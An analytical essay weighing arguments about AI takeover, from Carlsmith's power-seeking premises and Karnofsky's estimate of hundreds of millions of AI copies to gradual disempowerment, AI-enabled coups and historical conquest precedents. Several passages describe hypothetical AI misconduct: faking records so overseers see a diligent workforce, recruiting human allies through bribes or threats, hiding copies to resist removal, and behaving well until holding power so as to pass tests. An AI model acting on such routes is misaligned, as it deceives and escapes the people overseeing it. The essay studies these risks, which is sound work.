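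If somebody can't think of a route to power, that is weak evidence that none exists, especially when the AI is much better at finding routes. But Stockfish begins every game with sixteen pieces, the same as its opponent. With only a king it could never win, however well it moved. The analogy therefore needs an AI that starts with comparable resources or can get them. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it starts with a good deal, including an internet connection and many people willing to work for pay. How much an AI could do with those is an empirical question that we can't settle by analogy with chess.

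Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, does more than most to separate the steps. He gives six premises about what will happen by 2070, with a rough probability for each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. People can affordably build AI agents that plan, understand what power would do for them, and beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion (65%).
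2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build agents that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build agents that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these agents do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

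Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith stresses that the numbers are unstable, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The fifth premise is the step from AI agents seeking power to their having it. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is roughly that of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but far from the end of human control. On Carlsmith's original numbers, someone who now regards the first two premises as settled would put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%. Someone who grants the first four would put it at 38%, so even a world where AI agents seek power and do enormous damage would more likely than not avoid catastrophe.

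Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", for several reasons. The value of hacking skill depends on the defences of the time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, and some research needs laboratories and workers. An AI more capable than any person may still be less capable than a large organisation with good technology. He also cites the engineer Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". Extraordinary hacking skill is a supercapability, but becomes a superpower only if the defences are too weak to stop it. Bostrom's list is more persuasive as a list of supercapabilities than of superpowers.

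Carlsmith's first premise counts only skills that already bring people significant power, not capability in general. That is a sensible way to pick out dangerous systems, but anyone who applies the argument to an AI that is superb at mathematics must first show that it also has those skills.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he considers AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and asks how many copies there would be. Training such a system takes vastly more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations to train it and 10^14 operations per second to run one copy. The computation that went into training could therefore pay for:

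10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work

10^16 seconds ÷ (3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year) ≈ 300 million years of work

The developer could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same machines. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

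Grace complained that the usual argument for takeover leaves out how much thinking machines will do. Karnofsky's count is one attempt to estimate that amount.

Karnofsky's number of copies seems less far-fetched than it once did. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies, so all this hardware could in principle run 150 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing power as a whole. Another year of growth at the faster rate would raise the number of possible copies from 150 million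 to nearly 700 million.

The least certain number is 10^14, which comes from a report that bases its estimate on the human brain. A system that reached human level only by thinking at great length would need more computing power, so fewer copies could run. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) instead divide the number of tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI's models process in a day by the number a human worker processes in reading, thinking and writing. Their Epoch AI article gives 7 million digital workers, and its abstract gives tens of millions, but only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do.

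Karnofsky's training figure also looks too high. All the chips in the January 2026 count, running at full capacity, would need about two years to perform 10^30 operations. If human-level AI takes much less training than that, the training hardware will support fewer copies. A thousandth of the computation would be enough to run 300,000 copies for a year, instead of 300 million. The developer would then need other people's computers to run as many copies as Karnofsky describes, which makes it harder for one company, or one escaped AI, to reach that number unnoticed.

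Copies may also think faster than people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he adds that the physical world may respond too slowly for the copies to make full use of that speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, giving them the combined thinking time of 50 million people.

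None of these figures shows that the copies would work together against people. Karnofsky simply assumes that "for some weird reason" they do, because he only wants to know whether they would win. That is a fair way to isolate one step, but whether copies could trust one another is itself a difficult question. Companies would run most of these copies, and pay for their electricity, because the copies do useful work, so the population would grow this large only because people wanted it to.

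### Keeping power

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by cutting off their electricity, but he expects the AIs to overcome this by finding a headquarters where they can run servers safely. They might use bribes, threats or promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent property in their own names. Or they might stay on a company's servers and fake the records, so that managers see a hard-working AI workforce while the AIs do other things. In time the headquarters might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

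Keeping the number of AIs small might not do much to stop one from gaining power. If computers were plentiful but human-level AIs were rare, a single AI that escaped could rent servers through human allies and copy itself onto them. The result might look like an ordinary group of people running a trading firm.

Drug cartels recruit allies, hide money and hold territory, and some have lasted for decades, so parts of this story are quite believable. But no cartel has come close to defeating a major army. To do that, the AIs would need weapons or control of other people's weapons, and Carlsmith notes that large-scale research and manufacturing are difficult to hide. Karnofsky answers that AIs across the world would help, including the ones people were relying on for defence. The argument therefore depends even more on the assumption that the AIs cooperate here than it did in the fight to gain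 power.

An AI that gained power would lack some of the weaknesses that bring down human rulers. It wouldn't grow old, it could keep backup copies, and a biological weapon wouldn't hurt it. But it would inherit power stations, roads and factories built for people to run, and it would have to keep them working.

Whether people could take power back also depends on how early they noticed the problem. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to alert everyone by making clumsy attempts to gain power, and thinks a bad enough incident could lead to bans that now seem politically impossible. Several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, for example. But he also points out that governments still haven't solved climate change, though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Warnings might also become rarer as the danger grew, because more capable systems would be better at predicting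 which attempts people would catch.

Carlsmith also considers a stalemate in which an AI has hidden so many copies of itself that people could remove them only by doing something extreme, such as shutting down the internet. People might decide to share power with it instead. He doubts that this arrangement would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power and plenty of time to do it.

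## The view that people would hand power to AI

People who doubt an AI takeover think society can refuse to give AI systems money and authority, while those who expect one think a capable enough system would get them anyway. A third group of writers agrees that power is mostly social but doubts that anyone would refuse. They expect people to hand power to AI a little at a time, because each handover makes somebody richer, safer or less busy.

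An AI adviser could end up running a ministry without aiming to. The minister might notice that it writes better budgets than the staff and let it take over that work, then later let it answer letters and choose contractors too. After ten years, the ministry might have nobody left who knows how to draw up a budget, even though nobody ever decided that a machine should run the country's finances.

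### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems can't run without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

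In the economy, someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she has the money because someone pays for her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and with them most of their influence over what the economy produces.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even harsh governments have had a reason to build schools and keep the public fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil money or similar income. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so citizens have less influence. Citizens might also lose influence over a government that lived on taxes from AI companies.

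Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear along with their community, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, a belief could spread without doing people any good.

Competition pushes firms to replace people with AI even when the firms would rather not. A company that requires human approval is slower than one that doesn't, and it can't copy its best employee the way it could copy an AI. Employing people also means paying payroll taxes and following safety rules. Expectations add to the pressure, because if students think AI will soon do the accounting, fewer of them will train as accountants, and companies will then need AI to do it.

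Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, the payments would replace people's wages but make them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. They also think companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and the public opinion that might otherwise restrain them.

In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Neither outcome requires an AI system to seek power, and each system might do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough to prevent these outcomes.

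The argument gives a good reason to expect people's influence to shrink, but it probably exaggerates how much of that influence comes from being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, and rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. So votes and laws can protect people whose work the state doesn't need, at least for decades. But pensioners live in countries where other people still work, and Norway still needs nurses and soldiers. Nobody knows how long voting rights would last in a country that needed almost no one's work.

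People would also own the AI companies, so if wages disappeared, the income would go to them. That would concentrate power in a few human hands, which would be bad, but AI systems would hold that power only if the owners also let them do the investing and spending. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen because markets may become too fast and complicated for people to follow. This seems plausible, but it is a further step beyond the loss of wages.

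### Automated firms

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on intelligence and power, Patel expects automated firms to win by ordinary competition, which is a business version of the same idea. An earlier essay by Patel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), describes a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. Because AIs are digital, Patel argues, a company can copy, merge and scale them "at unprecedented speed". Patel thinks most people miss this and pay too much attention to how clever each model will be.

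For example, a human company with one superb branch manager can put that person in charge of only one branch. An automated company could put a copy of a superb AI manager in every branch within a week, and each copy would have all of head office's information. The company could beat its rivals even if the AI was no cleverer than the best human in the job. It would not need to fool anyone, since customers would buy its products for their lower prices and banks would lend to it because it repaid its loans.

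The company would still have shareholders, who could in principle dismiss the managers. Shareholders of large companies already leave nearly everything to managers, and they keep some control because they can replace them. But if AI managers were much better than human ones, the only sensible replacement for a bad AI manager would be another AI.

### Accumulating damage

People could also lose control of events without AI systems gaining much power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a superintelligence seizing control. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

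The disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs, which people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy. None of them would end civilisation, but a country where nobody trusts the news, the banks or the election results may handle a war or a financial crisis very badly. Kasirzadeh hopes this view can reconcile people who worry about present harms with those who worry about extinction.

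The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test because it depends on society crossing a critical threshold, and Kasirzadeh leaves locating that threshold to other work. Without a known threshold, almost any bad news about AI could count as a step towards collapse. Societies also recover from shocks and sometimes learn from them, so damage doesn't simply add up.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh's scenario and Kulveit's, observes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption is harder to defend in a scenario of collapse than in one of economic boom, because AI needs chip factories, power stations and heavy investment, which a collapsing society might stop supplying. In Kulveit's milder outcome the economy thrives, so progress has no obvious reason to stop.

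### A leader with an AI workforce

Handing power to AI might lead to domination most quickly through a human ruler. Patel objected that a lone scheming AI lacks authority. A president or a general already has authority but needs thousands of people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse. A leader with enough obedient AI systems would no longer need those people. Some researchers call a takeover of this kind an AI-enabled coup.

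Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated surveillance and weapons would weaken two restraints on even a totalitarian government, which now has to staff its police and army with people. It can't treat their families too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Individual officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. The same technology might let the government break up a protest before it grew.

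Alignment in the usual sense doesn't help here, since a would-be dictator wants a system that does whatever its user intends. Developers could instead train military and government systems to refuse unlawful orders. Such systems might resist a coup more reliably than soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed. But somebody would have to decide what counts as unlawful, and the leader's own lawyers would want to influence that decision.

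Strictly speaking, this would be a takeover by a person, but it could still end as an AI takeover. A ruler who had dismissed the human army would have to trust the machines that replaced it, and would have few people left to check on them. The machines would already have the weapons if they later acted on aims other than the ruler's.

### How much people have delegated

Delegation to AI is growing very fast in consumer software. Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that acts through a person's apps, in September 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reported that about a quarter of users open it every day and more than a quarter shop with it, spending over $200 per order on average. If "users"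 means everyone with an account, that is at least 2.5 million shoppers and half a billion dollars in orders.

According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, demand was so high that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had to get Stripe, the company's payments partner, to raise credit limits. Stripe lets the agent pay with a customer's saved payment method at more than a million businesses. At other businesses, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card for the approved purchase.

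OpenAI released its rival agents, called Dots, to its higher-paying customers in September 2026. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month and launched them in Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse, send emails and buy things without being asked, using whatever accounts the user connects. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, but asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*).

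Doing a lot of people's shopping gives AI agents little power. Delegation inside the AI companies could matter more. The AI Futures Project notes that these companies already use the latest models internally, and that some openly want AI to speed up AI research. If they let AI lead most of that research, they might hand over their most important activity before outsiders had time to react.

It is hard to tell from usage and spending figures how much authority businesses and governments have given AI. A quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to US Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026. The AI Futures Project cited a mid-2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI "daily or several times a week", and noted that the US Defense Department had just signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies. A business can use AI without giving it any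 authority, and the value of a military contract doesn't show what the software may decide.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest better measures, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. By those standards, usage figures are evidence that people are willing to delegate, but not that they have already lost much influence.

### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

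Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to delegate to AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they examine about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, in areas like criminal justice and child protection. Most of these rely on statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

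The AI Futures Project answers that institutions such as hospitals are the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may hesitate to buy a sepsis detector, but the project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. It also cites an incident in July 2025, when an untested update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok down, and after it was restored, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

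Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that by August 2024, people were using generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all US work hours. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are the wrong measure, and it is surely right about political power. In April 2025, news outlets suspected that a chatbot had suggested the formula behind new US tariffs. The government denied it, but a chatbot could have suggested the formula in a single conversation.

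Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that poorly controlled AI is bad for business. Besides Cruise, they cite Uber, which eventually had to sell its self-driving unit, notorious for its lax safety culture. They admit that companies often race to cut safety when others suffer the harm. This happened with steamboats, mining and meatpacking until regulation made companies pay for the harm.

This is a good answer where failures are visible and people can trace them to a company. It's less convincing for AI companies, governments and armed forces, the three adopters that matter most to the AI Futures Project. AI companies face little regulation of how they use AI internally, a government can't go bankrupt the way a taxi firm can, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

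The same company can also be both bold and cautious. OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on agents, less than a day after it delayed a newer model over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). The agents ran on the existing model, so the delay didn't postpone their access to people's inboxes and bank cards.

The reply also doesn't address much of Kulveit's argument, which concerns AI that works well. Companies that rely on bad AI lose customers, which slows delegation. But if AI managers turned out to be reliable, cheap and pleasant to deal with, the market would reward every company that gave them more authority, and the safety regulator would have no grounds to object.

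### Whether people could take the power back

An individual can quite easily take back power from an AI agent. Users of Meta's Muse agent choose which apps it can reach and can withdraw access later, according to ChannelNews' *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that each person "stays in control". This is probably true for someone who uses the agent to order groceries, since switching it off would at worst mean having to go to the shops.

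The minister with the budget-writing machine is in a worse position. The minister can switch it off in a second, but then people have to write the budget. The old staff have retired, the universities have stopped training new ones, and the records may be in a form that only the machine can follow. Meanwhile, other countries are still using their machines. The minister keeps the legal right to refuse the machine's advice, but refusing would do too much harm, so by Weber's test the machine has gained some power over the minister.

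Reversible actions, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards, would help with a mistaken payment or a deleted file but wouldn't bring back a lost profession. Taking power back is easiest at the beginning, but at that point AI has done little harm and few people see a reason to do it.

Dependence alone isn't domination, however. Modern countries couldn't give up electricity, but they aren't ruled by it. The budget machine is different because it makes choices, and people who depend on it may have to accept ones they dislike. They would be much safer if they could switch to a competing system that did what they wanted, but this would require the systems to be truly independent and at least one of them to be trustworthy. It would also help to keep enough trained people to run essential services at a reduced standard for a while, much as hospitals keep backup generators.

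### Where the three views part

The people who hold these three views could agree about most of the theory and still expect different futures, because they disagree about six things that evidence can help to settle:

1. How far has intelligence brought power to people, groups and species in the past? If it seldom has, a clever machine working alone looks less dangerous.
2. Can AI persuade people and predict events much better than people can? If so, the right to refuse it may not offer much protection.
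3. Could an AI agent get money, computers and physical means that nobody meant to give it? A takeover against people's will requires this, while gradual delegation doesn't.
4. Would an agent competent enough to gain power still follow its instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser?
5. Do today's agents show practical judgement in real work, where some have already failed badly? People have less reason to delegate to agents that don't.
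6. Would testing expose an unsafe system before people came to trust it? Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test AI in minor roles first, but a system that behaved well only until it had power could pass every one of those tests.

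## How far intelligence has brought power to people, groups and species

Patel points out that physicists don't run the world. People who expect an AI takeover can reply that chimpanzees don't either. Both points are true and compatible, because the first compares people with each other and the second compares humans with another species.

### Leaders and test scores

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after a statistical correction. At 0.27, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the better leader about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Leadership was more strongly related to other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence than to scores on written tests. This may be because appearing intelligent helps people lead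 more than being intelligent does, or because people assume that leaders are intelligent.

Better evidence comes from Sweden, where the army used to test the intelligence of almost every man at about 18, long before anyone knew who would rise to power. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 with records of everyone who ran for local or national office. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament 0.84, or about 10 and 13 points on the usual IQ scale. Family background explains only part of this, since elected politicians' lead over their own brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population.

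Intelligence helps people into office, but the most intelligent groups weren't the most powerful. Doctors had the highest intelligence scores in the study. Academic economists and political scientists came next, but had some of the lowest leadership scores. Members of parliament scored higher on intelligence than mayors, though Swedes commonly consider a mayor more influential than an ordinary member of parliament.

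*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army tests for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company had a higher cognitive score than 83% of men, which makes him bright but not rare. He scored higher than 92% of men in an interview with a psychologist, who looked for traits such as initiative, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. In predicting who became a chief executive, the interview had a weight of 58%, the cognitive test 31% and height 12%. Intelligence therefore matters more than height among Swedish executives, at least, although Patel suspected that the reverse might be true of extreme power.

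Even all three traits together are far from enough to make someone chief of a large company. About 18,000 men had a better combination of them than the median large-company chief and worked in management without reaching such a job. That is more than 100 for every man who did. Since they worked in management, a preference for medicine or research can't explain every case. They may have lacked luck, connections or some skill that nobody measured.

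An AI that did superbly on the written test but had none of the skills assessed in the interview would resemble the professors more than the executives. An AI with both would have better prospects, but so did the 18,000 managers, and that did not guarantee them power.

Studies of pay show a similar pattern but disagree about the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1% scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, made the same comparison in Finland and found that the relation became steeper near the top instead of levelling off. Of the best-paid 1%, 29% were in the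 highest of nine score bands. A later paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö found the Finnish pattern in Norway, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024).

Nobody has explained why Sweden differs, but the countries' results disagree mostly about the shape of the curve relating scores to pay. The average score of Finland's best-paid 1% was at the 80th percentile, which is close to the Swedish plateau. In Finland and Norway, some high scorers earned very little, but top earners hardly ever had the lowest scores, so intelligence seems closer to a requirement for high pay than a guarantee of it.

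### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

A leader might also be too clever. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a model in which people can follow someone up to about one standard deviation more intelligent than themselves, while anyone more intelligent than the leader becomes a critic. Suppose a leader is x standard deviations above the group's average, and Φ(x) is the share of the group below that level. Then:

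People who understand the leader = Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1)

People who criticise the leader = 1 − Φ(x)

The leader does best where the gap between these shares is widest. The gap is 2Φ(x) − Φ(x − 1) − 1, and it stops growing where the bell curve is twice as high at x − 1 as at x. The ratio of those two heights is e^(x − 1/2), so:

x = 1/2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.2

The ideal leader is therefore about 18 IQ points above the group's average. Someone three standard deviations above that average would have almost no net support, because only about 2% of the group could follow what they said.

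*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the model on middle managers in multinational companies. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated 379 managers, 171 of whom had intelligence scores. Ratings for most kinds of good leadership rose with IQ until about 120 and then fell. The model had predicted a peak at 124, because office workers score a little above average.

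This is no reason to feel reassured about superintelligence. The sample is small, and the ratings measure people's opinions of the managers rather than the managers' achievements. The two can differ, since Antonakis and colleagues also describe research in which the most brilliant American presidents performed best in office but won election by the narrowest margins. The model also assumes that very clever leaders can't put things simply without sounding condescending. A system that could write a different explanation for every reader might not have that problem.

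### Why weak correlations can mislead

All these studies compare people with one another, and people are fairly similar in intelligence. The studies could therefore find only a weak link between intelligence and power even if large differences in intelligence mattered a great deal. Similarly, among racing cars with almost identical engines, engine power would correlate only weakly with winning because drivers, tyres and luck would decide most of the races, yet a car with a lawnmower engine would lose every time.

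Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. If a correlation is r across the whole population, and a sample has only a fraction u of the population's spread, the correlation in the sample will be about:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.28 in a sample with half the spread in intelligence, and to 0.11 in a sample with a fifth of the spread. Each point of intelligence has the same effect as before, but people differ by fewer points, so other factors explain more of the differences in outcomes. Judge, Colbert and Ilies corrected for samples narrower than the human population when they raised their estimate from 0.21 to 0.27. Their correction can't be used to estimate the effect of intelligence outside the human range.

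In humans, intelligence and leadership have a correlation of 0.27, so each standard deviation of intelligence goes with 0.27 standard deviations of leadership. If that trend continued in a straight line, a mind ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would, oddly, be only 2.7 above average in leadership, or roughly the best of 300 people. A city of a million has more than 3,000 people who lead that well, so leadership at that level is not enough by itself to dominate humanity.

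But there is no good reason to expect power to rise in a straight line with intelligence. Even among people, as intelligence rises, the gains from more of it grow for Finnish earners, shrink for Swedish earners and turn into losses for middle managers. The studies are good evidence that an AI slightly cleverer than clever people wouldn't gain much power from that alone, but they are very little guide to an AI whose lead over people is larger than the differences between people.

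### Countries with higher test scores

Intelligence may matter more to groups than to individuals. The economist Garett Jones argues in *Hive Mind* that people who do better on tests are on average more patient and cooperative, which also benefits those around them. According to Quartz's *Having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you*, one more IQ point is associated with 1% more income within a country, while one more point in a country's average IQ is associated with 6% more income when countries are compared. Over 15 points, these differences compound to 16% within a country and 140% between countries.

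Patel uses Jones's work to explain why inventors don't rule. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain, with many people like him, built a global empire.

Figures for countries are much less reliable than those for individuals. The best-known source is a database of national IQs that Jones used in earlier research. Rebecca Sear (2023), in *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps in research*, objects that papers keep promoting the idea that the average person in sub-Saharan Africa is close to intellectual impairment. Such a result reflects the tests and samples more than the people. Sear told Retraction Watch that the database has "absolutely no scientific merit whatsoever", and Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* credits Sear's campaign with two retractions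 so far. Jones also uses better data, from school tests in mathematics and literacy. But rich countries can afford better schools, so the link between wealth and scores probably exists partly because wealth raises scores.

Arnold Kling, in *Great Minds and Hive Minds*, suspects that Jones's figures reflect a statistical illusion. If we sorted 1,000 people by IQ into 50 groups of 20, averaging would cancel out much of the luck in individual incomes. A correlation of 0.3 between individuals' IQs and incomes would become one of about 0.8 between the groups' averages, even though nobody in a group had helped anyone else. This is a good warning about correlations, but it doesn't explain Jones's figures. Averaging in this way leaves the income gain per IQ point about the same, while Jones's gain is six times as large between countries as between individuals.

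One objection to the 1% gain, from a post on Econlib, is that intelligence predicts job performance better than it predicts pay, perhaps because norms of equality make pay vary less than productivity within a country. If so, the 1% understates what intelligence does for individuals, and there is less of a paradox to explain.

If Jones is even partly right, the evidence fits Patel's automated firm better than it fits a lone genius. But Jones describes "power to": people of ordinary ability earn more when they live among clever ones. Britain's empire shows that a country can turn this into power over others, but we can't tell from test scores when a group will try.

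### Chimpanzees and culture

Humans are so much more intelligent than chimpanzees that comparing the two avoids restriction of range. Whether chimpanzees survive now depends mostly on what humans decide. By analogy, something far more intelligent than humans would decide what happens to us. But this is a single case, and humans differ from chimpanzees in other ways that might explain our power over them.

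In *Better without AI*, David Chapman argues that the timing doesn't fit the view that intelligence gave humans their power. He says humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and technologies that gave people much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He adds that the Industrial Revolution increased human power dramatically without any matching increase in inborn intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also credit knowledge and technology, but this doesn't explain why only humans accumulated so much of them.

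*The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, attributes humanity's success to accumulated culture. People copy one another so well that each generation can keep most of what earlier ones learned and add a little more. Henrich describes the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people lived there on foods that included a fern called nardoo. The explorers ate nardoo too, but without the full traditional preparation, which removes a toxin, and they wasted away while eating plenty of it. They were no less intelligent than the local people, but they lacked a recipe that nobody could have worked out in a few weeks.

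Henrich also draws on an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else.

Chapman overstates the case a little. Long before farming, people with stone tools had crossed the sea to Australia and spread to every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees never left Africa. These people probably also helped wipe out many of the largest animals they met. Still, they had far less power than their descendants.

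Intelligence still matters if human power comes from culture, because absorbing culture is itself a mental ability. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to read or farm. Most likely, a fairly small change in how well our ancestors learned from one another allowed knowledge to build up, which eventually gave people their power. This makes it less likely that a brilliant machine could become powerful by working everything out alone, but it also suggests that a new kind of learner can become very powerful without being much better at solving any single problem.

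For humans this took hundreds of thousands of years. A language model, trained on much of what they wrote down, begins roughly where Henrich's story ends. It does miss whatever nobody wrote down, which includes a lot of practical skill. (Burke and Wills wouldn't have found the recipe for nardoo in a library either.)

A more important difference is that people have this culture too, whereas chimpanzees couldn't use the knowledge humans had built up. An AI that had only read our books would face the people who wrote them, who also control the factories, laboratories and armies built with that knowledge. To have the advantage over people that humans have over chimpanzees, AI systems would have to build up a large stock of their own knowledge that people couldn't understand. That could happen if AI systems did most research and learned mainly from one another.

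### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Small groups of people have also taken over large societies without being any more intelligent than the people they conquered. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, collected three cases in the essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020):

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later.
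- Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men, in the middle of an empire of perhaps ten million people.
- Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515. This gave Portugal, a country of little more than a million people, a hold on much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of the Aztecs to suggest that a superintelligence would have weapons nobody could imagine. Kokotajlo makes nearly the opposite point, that an AI might not need an overwhelming lead. The Europeans had better ships, steel and guns, but their lead was far from godlike, and some of their advantage came from experience of war and diplomacy.

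Historians now give the conquerors themselves much less credit than they once did. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards carried out the conquest alone. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. The survivors recovered in Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs, and when Cortés came back, tens of thousands of local allies did most of the fighting. By then smallpox had swept through the city and killed the new emperor. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were finishing a civil war, which many historians trace to an epidemic that killed the previous emperor. He too found allies among peoples the Incas had conquered.

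Disease can't be the whole explanation, because Albuquerque made his conquests in Asia, which already had the same diseases as Europe. But he also took much less territory. A local privateer helped him at Goa, he failed to capture Aden in 1513, and he held a string of ports rather than the empires behind them.

The allies make these cases weaker evidence of what a few clever people can do alone, but they may also make them more worrying precedents for an AI takeover. Tlaxcala's leaders didn't mean to hand Mexico to Spain. They wanted the newcomers' help to defeat an old enemy. Social power doesn't protect a society very well if its members are ready to use an outsider against one another. Governments or companies that would never surrender to an AI might similarly give it a great deal of power to help them against a rival.

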